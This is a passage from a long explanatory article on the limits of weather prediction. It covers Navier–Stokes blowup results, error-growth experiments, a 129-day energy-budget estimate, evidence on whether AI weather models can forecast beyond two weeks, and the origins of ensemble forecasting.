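Palmer's account of real forecasts is compatible with this. Observations a few tens of kilometres apart capture the large patterns well but leave kilometre-scale errors almost as large as they can be. These small errors can barely grow, while the large-scale ones start growing immediately. The real butterfly effect becomes the main obstacle only after forecasters have made the large-scale errors much smaller, as Selz and Craig did artificially. Until then, better observations can still extend forecasts,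 though each improvement adds less than the one before.

### What the Navier–Stokes equations allow

Weather models approximate the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of a viscous fluid such as air. While a solution of these equations stays smooth, it depends continuously on its starting state, so for any lead time and tolerance, a small enough initial error will keep the forecast within that tolerance. Taken literally, Lorenz's claim can therefore hold for the Navier–Stokes equations only if their solutions can stop being smooth, or if one starting state can have several futures.

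In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute included the question of whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth among its seven Millennium Prize Problems. It was still unsolved in 2024, when Palmer wrote that no one knew whether the finite horizon was a rigorous property of the equations. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that smoothness can fail, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. An internal AI system produced the proof, which was checked in the proof language Lean. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards, growing longer and thinner. The vortex speeds up without bound in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite.

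Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, have since produced the same failure with an arbitrarily weak force, provided the fluid is already moving. They also cite an announcement by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of a breakdown with no force at all. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, started from any given smooth flow and constructed one nearby, with the same initial velocity, that breaks down. What counts as nearby depends on how closeness is measured. For a fluid starting at rest, forces that cause a breakdown lie arbitrarily close to every smooth force if the measure gives little weight to fine spatial detail, but not if it gives more.

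These results rule out one way of refuting Lorenz's claim. If every smooth flow had stayed smooth, a small enough initial error would always have extended the forecast, and the finite horizon could have been only an approximation for real, slightly viscous fluids. But the results do not prove the claim. Until a flow breaks down it is smooth, so a smaller initial error still gives a better forecast. The claim also requires tiny initial differences to lead to substantially different flows after the breakdown. Past that point, mathematicians have only the generalised solutions that Jean Leray introduced in 1934, and one starting state may allow several of them. Dallas Albritton, Elia Brué and Maria Colombo have shown that two different solutions of this kind can start from rest under the same force, but their force is singular at the first instant.

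The proofs also concern specially constructed flows of constant density. Nobody has shown that ordinary turbulence, let alone air with clouds and varying density, behaves like these flows. As of December 2026, mathematicians therefore still don't know whether the real butterfly effect is a rigorous property of the Navier–Stokes equations, even though they have solved the Millennium problem that Palmer linked to it.

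Forecasters would gain almost nothing if forecasts turned out to have no finite limit. The −5/3 slope ends at a scale of about a millimetre, where viscosity smooths the air. Below that scale, errors grow at a single rate, doubling roughly once a second, so each halving of the initial error adds only about a second to the forecast. A forecaster who had measured the whole atmosphere to the millimetre, and then improved the measurement a thousandfold, would extend the forecast by about ten seconds.

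## Measuring the limit for weather

The argument about small eddies gives a reason to expect a finite limit, but it doesn't give a reliable number of days. To get a number, researchers have to measure how fast errors grow, either in past weather or in a model of the atmosphere. They search the record for times when the weather was similar, compare forecasts made on successive days, or run one model from two nearly identical starting points.

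### Searching the record for similar weather

Lorenz used the term analogues for two atmospheric states that closely resemble each other. A researcher can treat one as the other plus a small error, then measure how quickly the two diverge over the following days. The method needs no model, so model error cannot affect it, but it assumes that the measured variables describe the state well enough and that the record contains close pairs.

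In *Atmospheric Predictability as Revealed by Naturally Occurring Analogues* (1969), Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily maps of the Northern Hemisphere, with values at 1,003 points. He compared each map with those from other years within a month of the same date, and found many mediocre analogues but no good ones. The smallest differences took about eight days to double, but they were already large enough for saturation to have slowed their growth. Lorenz therefore assumed that the growth rate falls linearly as the error grows, so that an error at two-thirds of its ceiling grows at a third of the rate of a tiny one. He extrapolated that very small errors would double in about 2.5 days. In *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024), Shen, Pielke and colleagues attribute the need to extrapolate to the short record.

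A few more decades of maps would barely help. The number of close matches falls exponentially with the number of independent quantities that describe the state, as Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026) point out in *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*. They tried the method on a much simpler flow than the atmosphere, using a 1,000-second record of wind speed at one point in a wind tunnel, with 25,000 readings a second. They described each state by three successive readings and looked for its 50 closest matches among about ten million readings from an earlier part of the record.

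With that much data, the method worked. Differences grew exponentially, then more slowly, then levelled off, and close matches diverged faster than poor ones, as Lorenz had expected. But the measured Lyapunov exponent depended on how good the matches were. Granero Belinchon and colleagues think that poor matches over-represent rare events in which errors grow more slowly. The same bias could affect Lorenz's estimate, since he had only mediocre analogues.

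### Comparing one day's forecast with the next

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre, runs one of the leading global weather models every day to forecast many days ahead. Monday's and Tuesday's runs both include a forecast for Wednesday. If the model has not changed in between, the two forecasts differ only because Tuesday's run starts from newer observations. Lorenz realised that he could treat Monday's run as a copy of Tuesday's with an initial error the size of a one-day forecast error, and track the difference between them through Thursday, Friday and beyond.

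In 1982 Lorenz compared ECMWF forecasts for 100 days from 1 December 1980 with each other and with the actual weather. The gap between two forecasts comes only from their different starting conditions, whereas the gap between a forecast and the actual weather also includes model error. The difference between these two gaps shows how much forecasters could gain from a better model. Lorenz concluded that ten-day forecasts could become as good as seven-day forecasts then were, even without improving the one-day forecast.

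The method requires little extra computation because the forecasts already exist. It relies on errors growing in the model as they do in the atmosphere, and it cannot show how errors much smaller than a one-day forecast error would grow.

### Running one model twice

In a twin experiment, researchers run a model, change its starting state slightly and run it again. Lorenz's accidental rerun was a twin experiment. The limit is the lead time at which the gap between the two runs stops growing. Unlike the other two methods, this one lets researchers make the initial error as small as they like. But it measures the predictability of the model, and the result applies to the atmosphere only if errors grow the same way in both.

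The two-week figure came from experiments of this kind. In 1966 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, reported on whether the world should try to observe the whole atmosphere at once. The answer depended on how far ahead forecasters could predict with good observations. The panel compared three early models of the global atmosphere. In the one it found most realistic, built by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa at the University of California, Los Angeles, errors doubled in about five days. The panel therefore put the limit at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer".

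The experiments gave a wider range. Shen and colleagues quote a passage in which all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere disappears after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the form of the initial error. In Joseph Smagorinsky's model, errors grew slowly for a month while the simulated weather was nearly periodic, then doubled every six or seven days. Smagorinsky later put the limit at three weeks or more. Shen and colleagues regard the two-week limit as a hypothesis based on extrapolation from 1960s models.

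They are right about its origin. An error that doubles every five days doubles 2.8 times in two weeks, growing sevenfold. Errors double much faster in current models. In the AI weather models that Garg and colleagues tested, they double every 33 to 37 hours and so grow sevenfold in about four days. Today's forecasts remain useful for longer than that because they start from much smaller errors. The two-week figure has therefore survived, although the doubling time behind it was several times too long.

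### The Global Atmospheric Research Programme

A limit of two weeks, rather than three or four days, made it easier for governments to justify paying to observe the whole planet. Forecasting that far ahead also required global observations, because weather on the far side of the world can affect a local forecast within two weeks. In 1967 the World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up the Global Atmospheric Research Programme to improve forecasts from one day to several weeks ahead, and to understand what determines the statistics of the atmosphere, and so the climate.

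Its largest project, the global experiment of 1979, ran for a year from December 1978. Participating countries combined the ordinary weather network with five geostationary satellites, others in polar orbit, more than 300 drifting buoys in the southern oceans, and extra ships, aircraft and balloons in the tropics. Researchers obtained the first detailed year-long record of nearly the whole atmosphere, which they used to test models and to learn which observations improved forecasts most. The experiment also showed the value of satellites over the southern oceans, which had few weather stations.

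Forecasts fell well short of two weeks. About a decade later, ECMWF's forecasts were useful for around seven days, according to Zhang, Sun and colleagues in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere improved most in the following decades as satellite coverage grew, and are now almost as good as those for the Northern Hemisphere.

### Modern twin experiments

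Fuqing Zhang, a meteorologist at Pennsylvania State University, and his colleagues studied how much of the gap between seven or ten days and two weeks forecasters could still close. They used ECMWF's operational model, with boxes about 9 kilometres wide, to make groups of ten 20-day forecasts, starting on three consecutive days in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set, the starting states differed by as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty about the atmosphere. In the other, the differences were a tenth as large, which they treated as nearly perfect measurement. They then tracked how far the forecast winds drifted apart about 5.5 kilometres up, between 40 and 60 degrees of latitude.

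With today's initial errors, the forecasts stopped drifting apart after 10 to 12 days. With errors a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days. The smaller errors took three to four days to grow to the size of today's, and the forecasts then drifted apart as the others had. A forecast for 8 January 2016, when northern Europe was in a severe cold spell, illustrates the loss of predictability. The run began 15 days earlier with a tiny initial error. It predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States, where temperatures were in fact near normal.

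The gains from better measurement follow a growth law that Lorenz proposed in 1982 and others later modified:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the energy of the error as a share of its ceiling, and a is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems. In a twin experiment, b represents the rate at which small motions such as thunderclouds add new error. When b is above zero, the forecast horizon is finite even with a perfect start. The table uses a = 0.7 and b = 0.0006 per day, values chosen here to roughly match the gain that Zhang and colleagues found.

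| Initial error energy, as a share of the ceiling | Days until it reaches 50% | Days until it reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (roughly today) | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| 0.0001 (wind errors ten times smaller) | 9.9 | 13.1 |
| 0 | 10.1 | 13.2 |

The tenfold improvement adds three and a half days, and removing the rest of the error adds only about four hours. Zhang and colleagues likewise concluded that reducing the error further might gain only hours or minutes. But they estimate that cutting today's errors by a fifth would add about a day, and halving them about two.

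The two right-hand columns show how much the limit depends on the tolerance. Li and colleagues report that most studies place the limit where the error passes 95 per cent of its ceiling, while some use 71 per cent. Because energy varies with the square of the error, these thresholds correspond to about 90 and 50 per cent of the ceiling in energy. Always predicting the climatological average gives errors of about 71 per cent of the ceiling, so beyond that point a single forecast is on average worse than climatology. Studies of the same model can therefore give limits three days apart only because they use different tolerances.

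The limit also depends on the size of the weather system. Zhang and colleagues found that forecasts with nearly perfect starting conditions lost all skill within three days for features smaller than 200 kilometres, within five days below 400 kilometres and within ten days below 1,000. *Disillusionment and rebirth of deterministic weather forecasting and climate prediction* (Mu, Duan and Qin, 2025) lists the much shorter times that Lorenz calculated in 1969. For a wavelength of 5,000 kilometres, typical of mid-latitude weather systems, the horizon was 3.2 days, which real forecasts passed long ago. Only the largest wavelength, 40,000 kilometres, gave a horizon close to two weeks, at 16.8 days. Lorenz's model was therefore a poor source for the two-week figure, which many accounts attribute to him.

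Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the test with an American model with boxes 3 kilometres wide and different physics. They could make only one pair of ten-day runs, but the errors grew at a similar rate. The result is therefore less likely to come from a quirk of ECMWF's model, though both models could share a fault. They suspect that errors will grow faster in finer models, which would make their estimate slightly optimistic. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned both the method and the experiments, and Zhang's team answered them in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020).

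Falko Judt, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, ran twin experiments with another global model detailed enough to simulate thunderstorms directly. Vonich and Hakim cite his 2018 and 2020 papers as finding that errors levelled off at 17 days in mid-latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. The mid-latitude figure differs from Zhang's by two days, too little to mean much given the different models, starting errors and weather. The tropical result is more informative. Large errors grow more slowly in the tropics, which lack the strong temperature contrasts that feed mid-latitude storms.

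Twin experiments with simpler models can give very different answers. Encyclopedia.pub mentions an extension of Lorenz's 1965 model in which errors took about 100 days to level off. The best reason to trust the modern estimates is that their models also forecast real weather well, whereas nobody can check the simpler models this way.

Mu and colleagues argue that the limit may also vary between weather events. A heavy rainstorm may cover a few thousand square kilometres and last a few hours, and its limit may be two weeks or less. A winter cold spell can cover millions of square kilometres and last a week, and Mu and colleagues suggest that forecasters could predict some cold spells more than two weeks ahead. If so, two weeks is an average for mid-latitude weather, and the limit for a single event can be longer or shorter.

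### Where forecasts stand now

Forecasters usually judge a global forecast by its anomaly correlation, which measures how well the predicted departures from climatology match the observed ones. By convention, a forecast is useful while the correlation stays above 60 per cent. In Zhang's experiments, the correlation fell to that level after about 10 days with today's initial errors and after 13 to 15 days with errors a tenth as large. *Predictability limit*, Penn State's account of the work, says new technology should provide the extra days over the coming decades.

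*New Study on the Predictability of the Middle Atmosphere* (German Aerospace Center, DLR, 2025) puts the practical limit at 10 days to two weeks for the lower atmosphere, and *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* (Dumé, 2026) puts it at about 14 days for current models. The higher figures are for forecasts that retain some information, while ten days is the limit for a single forecast to pass the 60 per cent test.

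Ensembles retain some skill for longer than single forecasts. In 2015, Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher of ECMWF found that an ensemble's probabilities remained more accurate than those from climatology up to about 23 days ahead. This is compatible with a two-week limit for single forecasts because an ensemble average smooths out the details on which its members disagree. Any detectable advantage over climatology also counts as skill, even one too small to help someone plan a particular day.

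Vonich and Hakim have produced single forecasts with skill beyond 30 days, but only by adjusting the starting states after the weather had happened.

### The 129-day estimate

In 2026 Wei Zhang, Zoltan Toth and colleagues published *A New Approach to Estimating the Limit of Predictability*, which bases its estimate on the atmosphere's energy budget instead of on error growth. Toth told Dumé that earlier studies had to make "somewhat arbitrary" assumptions about the tiniest errors because neither observations nor models can capture them.

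The team first imagines an atmosphere that exchanges no energy with space. If it follows fixed rules and forecasters know its state perfectly, they can forecast it forever. The real atmosphere absorbs sunlight, whose photons arrive with random, unknowable phases. This adds unpredictable disturbances, first at the smallest scales and later at larger ones. The team argues that once sunlight has replaced all the energy present at the start, the atmosphere retains no usable information about its initial condition.

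To find out how long that takes, they divide the energy in the atmosphere by the rate at which radiation replaces it, and get 129 days, give or take 7. A rough check with standard values gives a similar answer. The air above each square metre of the Earth's surface holds about 2.6 billion joules, and the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Dividing the first by the second gives 10.8 million seconds, or about 125 days.

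Useful weather forecasts are unlikely to reach day 129, even in theory. Adrien (2026) reports in *La limite de prédiction météorologique serait de... 129 jours* that the researchers think useful forecasts could extend at most about 57 days beyond today's 14, to about 71 days. They expect any skill in the remaining 57 or so days before day 129 to be too weak to show up by today's standards.

Even 71 days is an upper bound, and the true limit could be far lower. The calculation shows how long the original energy stays in the atmosphere, but a forecaster needs to know how that energy is arranged, and chaos can scramble the arrangement while all the energy remains. Random disturbances from sunlight begin at once. If they grow as errors do in the modern twin experiments, they will ruin a forecast of mid-latitude weather in two to three weeks. Toth's objection to assumptions about tiny errors has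 some merit, but the twin experiments also tested errors only ten times smaller than today's, and starting with these smaller errors extended forecasts by three to four days.

The figure of 129 days is not a strict ceiling either, because it is the average time that energy spends in the store, calculated by dividing the store by the flow through it. If new energy mixes evenly with old, 37 per cent of the original remains after 129 days.

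Dumé's report quotes no scientist outside the team. Toth and his colleagues are now looking for independent ways to estimate the limit. Independent estimates would test the premise better than a more precise energy budget would.

The estimates in the table differ mainly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Charney's panel, 1966 | About two weeks in winter, longer in summer | Horizon extrapolated from a five-day doubling time in an early global model |
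| Lorenz's analogues, 1969 | Small errors double in about 2.5 days | Growth rate in real weather, extrapolated from poor matches |
| Lorenz's forecast comparison, 1982 | Ten-day forecasts could match the seven-day forecasts of the time | Possible gain without a better one-day forecast |
| Operational forecasts, 2025–2026 | About 10 days, or up to 14 by looser standards | Practical limit for single forecasts |
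| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 14 to 15 days | Time for mid-latitude wind errors a tenth of today's size to level off |
| Judt, 2018 and 2020 | About 17 days in mid-latitudes, over 20 in the tropics | Time for errors to level off in a storm-resolving model |
| Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015 | Up to about 23 days | Time until an ensemble is no better than climatology |
| Wei Zhang, Toth and colleagues, 2026 | 129 days, give or take 7 | Time for radiation to replace the atmosphere's energy |

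## Judging claims that AI has broken the two-week limit

The estimated limit of about two weeks for forecasting mid-latitude weather comes from physics-based models. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington reported that an AI weather model had followed the real weather for more than 30 days. Voosen (2025) covered the result for Science in *30-day forecast?* and noted that the tests had used only historical data.

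An AI weather model is a neural network trained on past weather, usually about 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the global atmosphere from observations and a weather model. Researchers give the network the state of the atmosphere at one moment and compare its output with the recorded state some hours later, usually 6 to 24. They adjust the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to shrink the difference, and repeat this over the whole record. To make a forecast, they put in today's state and feed each output back in as the next input, for as many days as they like. Most of these models contain no physics equations, yet they match or beat the best physics-based models on common measures out to about ten days, with a tiny fraction of the computing.

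### Fitting the start to the weather that followed

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, in a version with grid points one degree apart. They left the model alone and searched for starting states that would make it reproduce weather that had already happened:

1. Run GraphCast for two days from the ERA5 state.
2. Compare each six-hourly output with ERA5 for the same time, and add up the squared errors.
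3. Work out how a small change in each starting value would change that total, and move every value slightly in the direction that lowers it. This is gradient descent.
4. Repeat up to 100 times, then lengthen the run by three days and continue from the improved start.

They did this for 732 start times, midnight and noon on every day of 2020, fitting 14 days of weather each time. At ten days the squared error was on average 86 per cent lower than in GraphCast forecasts from the unadjusted ERA5 states, and the reduction was never below 77 per cent. An 86 per cent reduction in squared error is a reduction of about 63 per cent in ordinary error.

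The 30-day figures come from a smaller set of 61 starting states, which Vonich and Hakim fitted to the weather through day 32. In these runs the anomaly correlation stayed above the usual 60 per cent threshold for 27.5 days and remained statistically detectable to day 33. The forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary GraphCast forecasts are at five.

All 27.5 days of useful skill therefore fall inside the period the method had already used, and detectable skill ends one day after it. The runs fitted to only 14 days are more informative, because the later days are a real test. Their advantage over ordinary forecasts shrank after day 14 and disappeared near day 30. But a run that is nearly right on day 14 is in effect a new forecast from an accurate state that day, so it should keep some advantage for another two weeks.

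The starting states also have to be extremely precise. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from slightly different starts, the differences doubled about once a day. At that rate an error grows about four-billion-fold in 32 days, so a start that still gives a good forecast at the end must be right to nine or ten digits. Vonich and Hakim stopped the main set at 14 days because longer fits need finer adjustments than 32-bit numbers can hold, and they used 64-bit numbers for the longer runs. No instrument could measure the atmosphere this finely, and they say that finding such starts in real time remains an open question.

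They argue that if the real butterfly effect limits all forecasts to about two weeks, no starting state should give a skilful forecast of the real atmosphere beyond that. They found one for every date they tried. They think the simplest explanation is that large weather patterns are predictable for at least 30 days.

The main objection is that the adjustments overfit, matching one particular month of weather without correcting anything real. Each start contains 10.8 million adjustable values, which Vonich and Hakim point out is only about 1.6 per cent of the number of values they fitted. However, temperatures at neighbouring points and successive times are closely related, so the fitted weather contains far fewer independent values than that percentage suggests.

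Some of the adjustments look like real corrections. They are about as large as typical errors in estimates of the current weather. On average they strengthen the Hadley circulation, the overturning of air between the equator and the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of that circulation too weak. But when Vonich and Hakim added this average adjustment to the starting conditions of every forecast, it reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement came from adjustments specific to a single date, which is where any overfitting would occur.

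### Trying the same starts in a second model

If the adjusted starts are closer to the true atmosphere, they should improve forecasts in other models too. Vonich and Hakim tested this with Pangu-Weather, a Huawei AI model with a different design. Pangu-Weather's gain peaked at 21 per cent on day 4, when GraphCast's was 62 per cent, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. Their earlier study of the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest had found similar gains in both models, so that single case was misleading.

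The comparison is slightly unfair to the method because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two adjusted states that GraphCast uses, and converting the values to its finer grid adds errors. Even so, the gain is small. A 21 per cent cut in squared error is a cut of about 11 per cent in root-mean-square error. If errors double every 35 hours or so, as in the AI models that Garg and colleagues tested, the better starting states add roughly six hours of lead time.

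Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then reversed the experiment. They kept the ERA5 starting states and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, equal to 0.25 per cent of the model's parameter count, cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent. Adjusting the model therefore works as well as adjusting the starting state, so one cannot tell from the size of the improvement which of them was wrong. Allowing a different correction for each day of the forecast improved the fit again, as one would expect if the extra freedom were partly going into overfitting.

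They also tried to separate the two kinds of error by testing changes to the starting state on a second model, Pangu-Weather. The procedure kept a change only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and otherwise could change only GraphCast. The table gives the average reduction in error from the new starting states alone, for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, a standard measure of mid-level weather patterns.

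| Model run from the adjusted starts | Without the referee | With the referee |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather | 14% | 21% |

GraphCast's gain from changing the starting state fell by more than half when the changes also had to improve a second model's forecasts. The 21 per cent figure for Pangu-Weather is not an independent check, because the procedure used Pangu-Weather's errors on the later weather to decide which changes to keep. Both models were also trained on ERA5, so they may share its faults. Vonich and Hakim now write that these results make them less certain that the 30-day runs are evidence of a longer intrinsic limit.

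### The missing butterfly effect

The argument for 30 days also depends on whether errors grow in AI models as they do in the atmosphere. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model. They ran small ensembles of forecasts starting from 26 June 2021, once with differences in initial conditions as large as today's real uncertainty and once with differences a thousand times smaller.

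When the starting conditions differed by as much as today's uncertainty, the two models behaved much alike. When the differences were tiny, ICON showed the fast early growth that Palmer described, but Pangu-Weather's forecasts separated almost as slowly as they had with the larger differences. After three days the energy of the differences in Pangu-Weather was too small by a factor of about 100,000, or about 300 in wind speed. Taken at face value, Pangu-Weather's results imply that forecasters could extend their forecasts indefinitely by measuring more accurately. The test covers only one date because the finest ICON runs took 1.3 million processor-hours, compared with 16 for a Pangu-Weather experiment.

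Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the test from the same date with six AI models and looked for six signs of the effect that ICON shows. In ICON, tiny errors grow very fast, starting at the smallest scales and where rain is falling. They spread through air flowing out of the storms, and their pattern differs from that of today's larger errors. The forecast also has a finite limit, which is 12 to 13 days by the tolerance Selz and Craig chose.

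No AI model showed all six signs. Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora showed none. GraphCast and three others showed faster early error growth and some sign of a limit, but the cause was numerical noise. These models run on graphics processors that round numbers heavily, and the rounding errors were larger than the tiny differences under test. When Selz and Craig moved two of the models to ordinary processors, the fast growth vanished. In GraphCast it weakened, and the apparent limit moved from about 15 days to about 17. GraphCast's error growth is therefore poor evidence about the atmosphere's limit.

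Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer models that produce ensembles by adding their own random variation. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread to larger scales over five days, as they should. The fast early growth at small scales was missing, but this is a weaker test than Selz and Craig's because in three of the models the small-scale differences started about as large as they could get and had no room to grow. Only NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network, started with much smaller differences, and these did not grow as expected. Chen and colleagues also used the same single start date as Selz and Craig.

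### Models that predict the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the effect missing on many more dates, one a month through 2020 and 2021, and looked for the cause. They first trained networks to predict an earlier state from a later one.

Running a weather model backwards in time should fail, because friction and mixing erase small differences as time runs forwards, and a backward calculation has to magnify them. A hot spot in a metal bar, for example, spreads out and fades. To recover it, a backward calculation must amplify the faint warmth that remains, which also turns any tiny error into a large false hot spot. Physics-based models quickly break down when run backwards. But the AI model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on ERA5 predicted the past usefully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future.

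Their explanation is coarse-graining, the loss of small or fast detail from the training data. ERA5 comes from a model with boxes about 31 kilometres wide, and AI models usually learn from states 6 to 24 hours apart. A thunderstorm can form and die between two such states. The network learns the average effect of storms on large weather patterns but doesn't represent individual storms, so it lacks the small, fast motions through which tiny errors could grow. Leaving out these motions also makes backward prediction possible, because they are the first to blow up when a model runs in reverse.

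To test this, they used Lorenz's model of large weather patterns and small convection, which has eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of identical design, half of them to run backwards in time, on versions of the data that varied in completeness. Like AI weather models, the networks that learned only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast well, ran backwards and missed the butterfly effect. Their Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables was about eight times too small, so by the horizon formula, using such a network to measure the system's limit would give an answer about eight times too long.

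Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest interval behaved like the true system, in that tiny errors grew quickly and the backward runs blew up. Their forecasts of the slow variables were also about seven times worse. Leaving out the small motions therefore helps a forecaster who cares only about the large ones, but it makes the network useless for measuring how far ahead the full system can be forecast.

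Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same trade-off in real weather. Pangu-Weather has four separate networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasters normally use the 24-hour network for most of a forecast and the others only to fill in the hours between. When the team ran each network by itself, tiny errors grew faster as the step became shorter, and with the 1-hour network their growth approached that in ICON. Forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network and 2.0 days with the 1-hour one.

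The drop fits their account, but model error could also have caused it, because the 1-hour network runs 24 times for each day of forecast and adds a little error each time. The network also produced small-scale motion that ERA5 hardly contains, and its errors did not always grow fastest where rain was falling. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour network shows the real butterfly effect. The experiment with Lorenz's system is better evidence, because they knew its true equations. Networks without the fast variables kept their slow error growth even when the time step was as short as the one used to solve those equations.

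Selz and Craig give a somewhat different explanation. Estimates of the past atmosphere contain errors about a thousand times larger than the tiny differences in their tests, so a network trained on those estimates has no examples of how such differences grow. This may well contribute, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the effect also missing from networks trained on output from a simple climate model and from Lorenz's system. Those data contain no observational errors, so coarse-graining is more likely the main cause.

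### Real predictability or a smoother system

The long forecasts could mean that AI models capture predictability that physics-based models miss. Vonich and Hakim suggest that errors in small motions may affect large weather patterns only weakly. If so, the lack of a butterfly effect in AI models would be a sign that they represent the atmosphere accurately. Alternatively, AI models may forecast a smoother system than the real atmosphere, in which small errors grow too slowly.

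Today's forecasts cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict the same results for them. AI models accurately reproduce how errors as large as today's grow. According to Selz and Craig, small scales dominate error growth only when starting errors fall to 10 or 20 per cent of their present size, and no weather centre has come close to that.

The evidence suggests that the AI models simulate a smoother system than the real atmosphere. In the one test where researchers could check the answer, networks that lacked the small scales gave too long a forecast horizon. The large gains in GraphCast mostly did not carry over to Pangu-Weather, and correcting the model produced them just as well as correcting the starting conditions. Without data on later weather, the AI models in these studies lose useful skill at nine or ten days, well short of the two-week limit.

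Vonich and Hakim could still be right. The evidence that small-scale errors grow fast comes largely from physics-based models, which have faults of their own, and nobody has observed two almost identical atmospheres drift apart. Vonich and Hakim's work also shows that starting states contain errors that forecasters could in principle correct. The gain in Pangu-Weather suggests that the benefit of correcting them would be closer to hours than to weeks.

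### Questions to ask of a claimed extension

Claims of this kind will recur, and a reader can check most of them without running a model.

One test of such a claim is whether the method used information from after the start of the forecast. Vonich and Hakim say that theirs did. It is less obvious when a model's training data cover the test period, or when the starting state comes from a reanalysis such as ERA5, which uses some observations made hours after the nominal start time. Weather centres also fit their starting states to observations, but only to those they have received when they issue the forecast.

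A claim is more convincing if the result has been checked in another model or in real time. Running the improved initial conditions in a second model tests whether they are better in general or only suit the model that produced them. A real-time trial is stricter because it rules out later information. The forecaster publishes each forecast before the outcome is known, then scores them all, including the failures.

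Claims of skill beyond two weeks depend on what the forecast is compared with. Vonich and Hakim compared theirs with ordinary GraphCast forecasts, which are worse than climatology (the seasonal average) long before day 30. They treated an anomaly correlation as detectable down to about 0.32. A single forecast with that correlation, and with highs and lows of realistic strength, has a squared error of 2 × (1 − 0.32), or 1.36 times that of climatology, so predicting the seasonal average would be more accurate. At a correlation of 0.6 the ratio is 0.8, so the forecast is better than climatology.

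An ensemble mean is harder to beat than a single forecast at long lead times because it is smoother. If the forecaster in the last example shrank the predicted highs and lows to 32 per cent of their strength, the squared error would fall from 1.36 to about 0.90 times that of climatology, with no new information about the weather. Many AI models produce smoothed forecasts because their training penalises squared error, which can partly explain why they appear to beat a sharper physics-based forecast. Comparing them with the mean of a physics-based ensemble removes most of that advantage. AI forecasts for weeks two to six need the same comparison, although they predict averages over several days rather than the weather on a particular day.

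## Running an ensemble and reading it

A single forecast does not show how reliable it is on a particular day. Weather centres therefore run an ensemble of many forecasts, called members, that start from slightly different states or use slightly different versions of the model. How far the members drift apart measures the uncertainty.

Palmer shows why this is necessary with the 1963 Lorenz system. He starts the equations from a small ring of points, whose radius represents the likely initial error, and follows every point. A ring that starts in one part of the attractor travels round without growing. One that starts lower down stretches into a banana shape and then a boomerang shape, and it is unclear whether the real system will cross to the other lobe. When the ring starts almost midway between the lobes, the points scatter and the forecast is useless. The initial error is the same size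 each time, so the difference in how it grows comes entirely from where the ring starts. Finite-time exponents measure the same variation.

The two-week limit for weather is likewise an average, and a forecast can fail much sooner. In October 1987 forecasters failed to predict, even a few hours ahead, a storm that brought hurricane-force gusts to southern England. At the time, researchers were trying to predict how accurate each day's forecast would be. Palmer (2018) argues in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* that this would not have helped, because knowing that a forecast of a fairly quiet day was doubtful would not have led anyone to expect such a storm. A reliable ensemble could have included the storm among the possible outcomes.

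### From Epstein's equation to daily ensembles

According to Lewis (2005), in *Roots of ensemble forecasting*, Eric Eady was the first meteorologist to question strictly deterministic forecasts, in the early 1950s. Epstein (1969), in *Stochastic dynamic prediction*, proposed forecasting probabilities directly. He kept the deterministic laws of the atmosphere, but gave every possible starting state a probability and wrote an equation for how the probabilities change. Nobody can solve that equation for a full weather model. Even a simplified version, which follows only the averages, variances and covariances of the variables, needs 501,500 equations for a model with 1,000 variables. Doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples the number of equations.

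Leith (1974) examined an approach that needs less computing, which draws a limited number of starting states at random and runs the ordinary model from each. Du (2007) reports in *Uncertainty and Ensemble Forecast* that Leith found eight of these runs, or members, were enough for a good average forecast. In an ideal ensemble of N members, the squared error of the average is 1 + 1/N times that of an infinitely large ensemble, so with eight members it is 12.5 per cent larger. Estimating probabilities takes more members.

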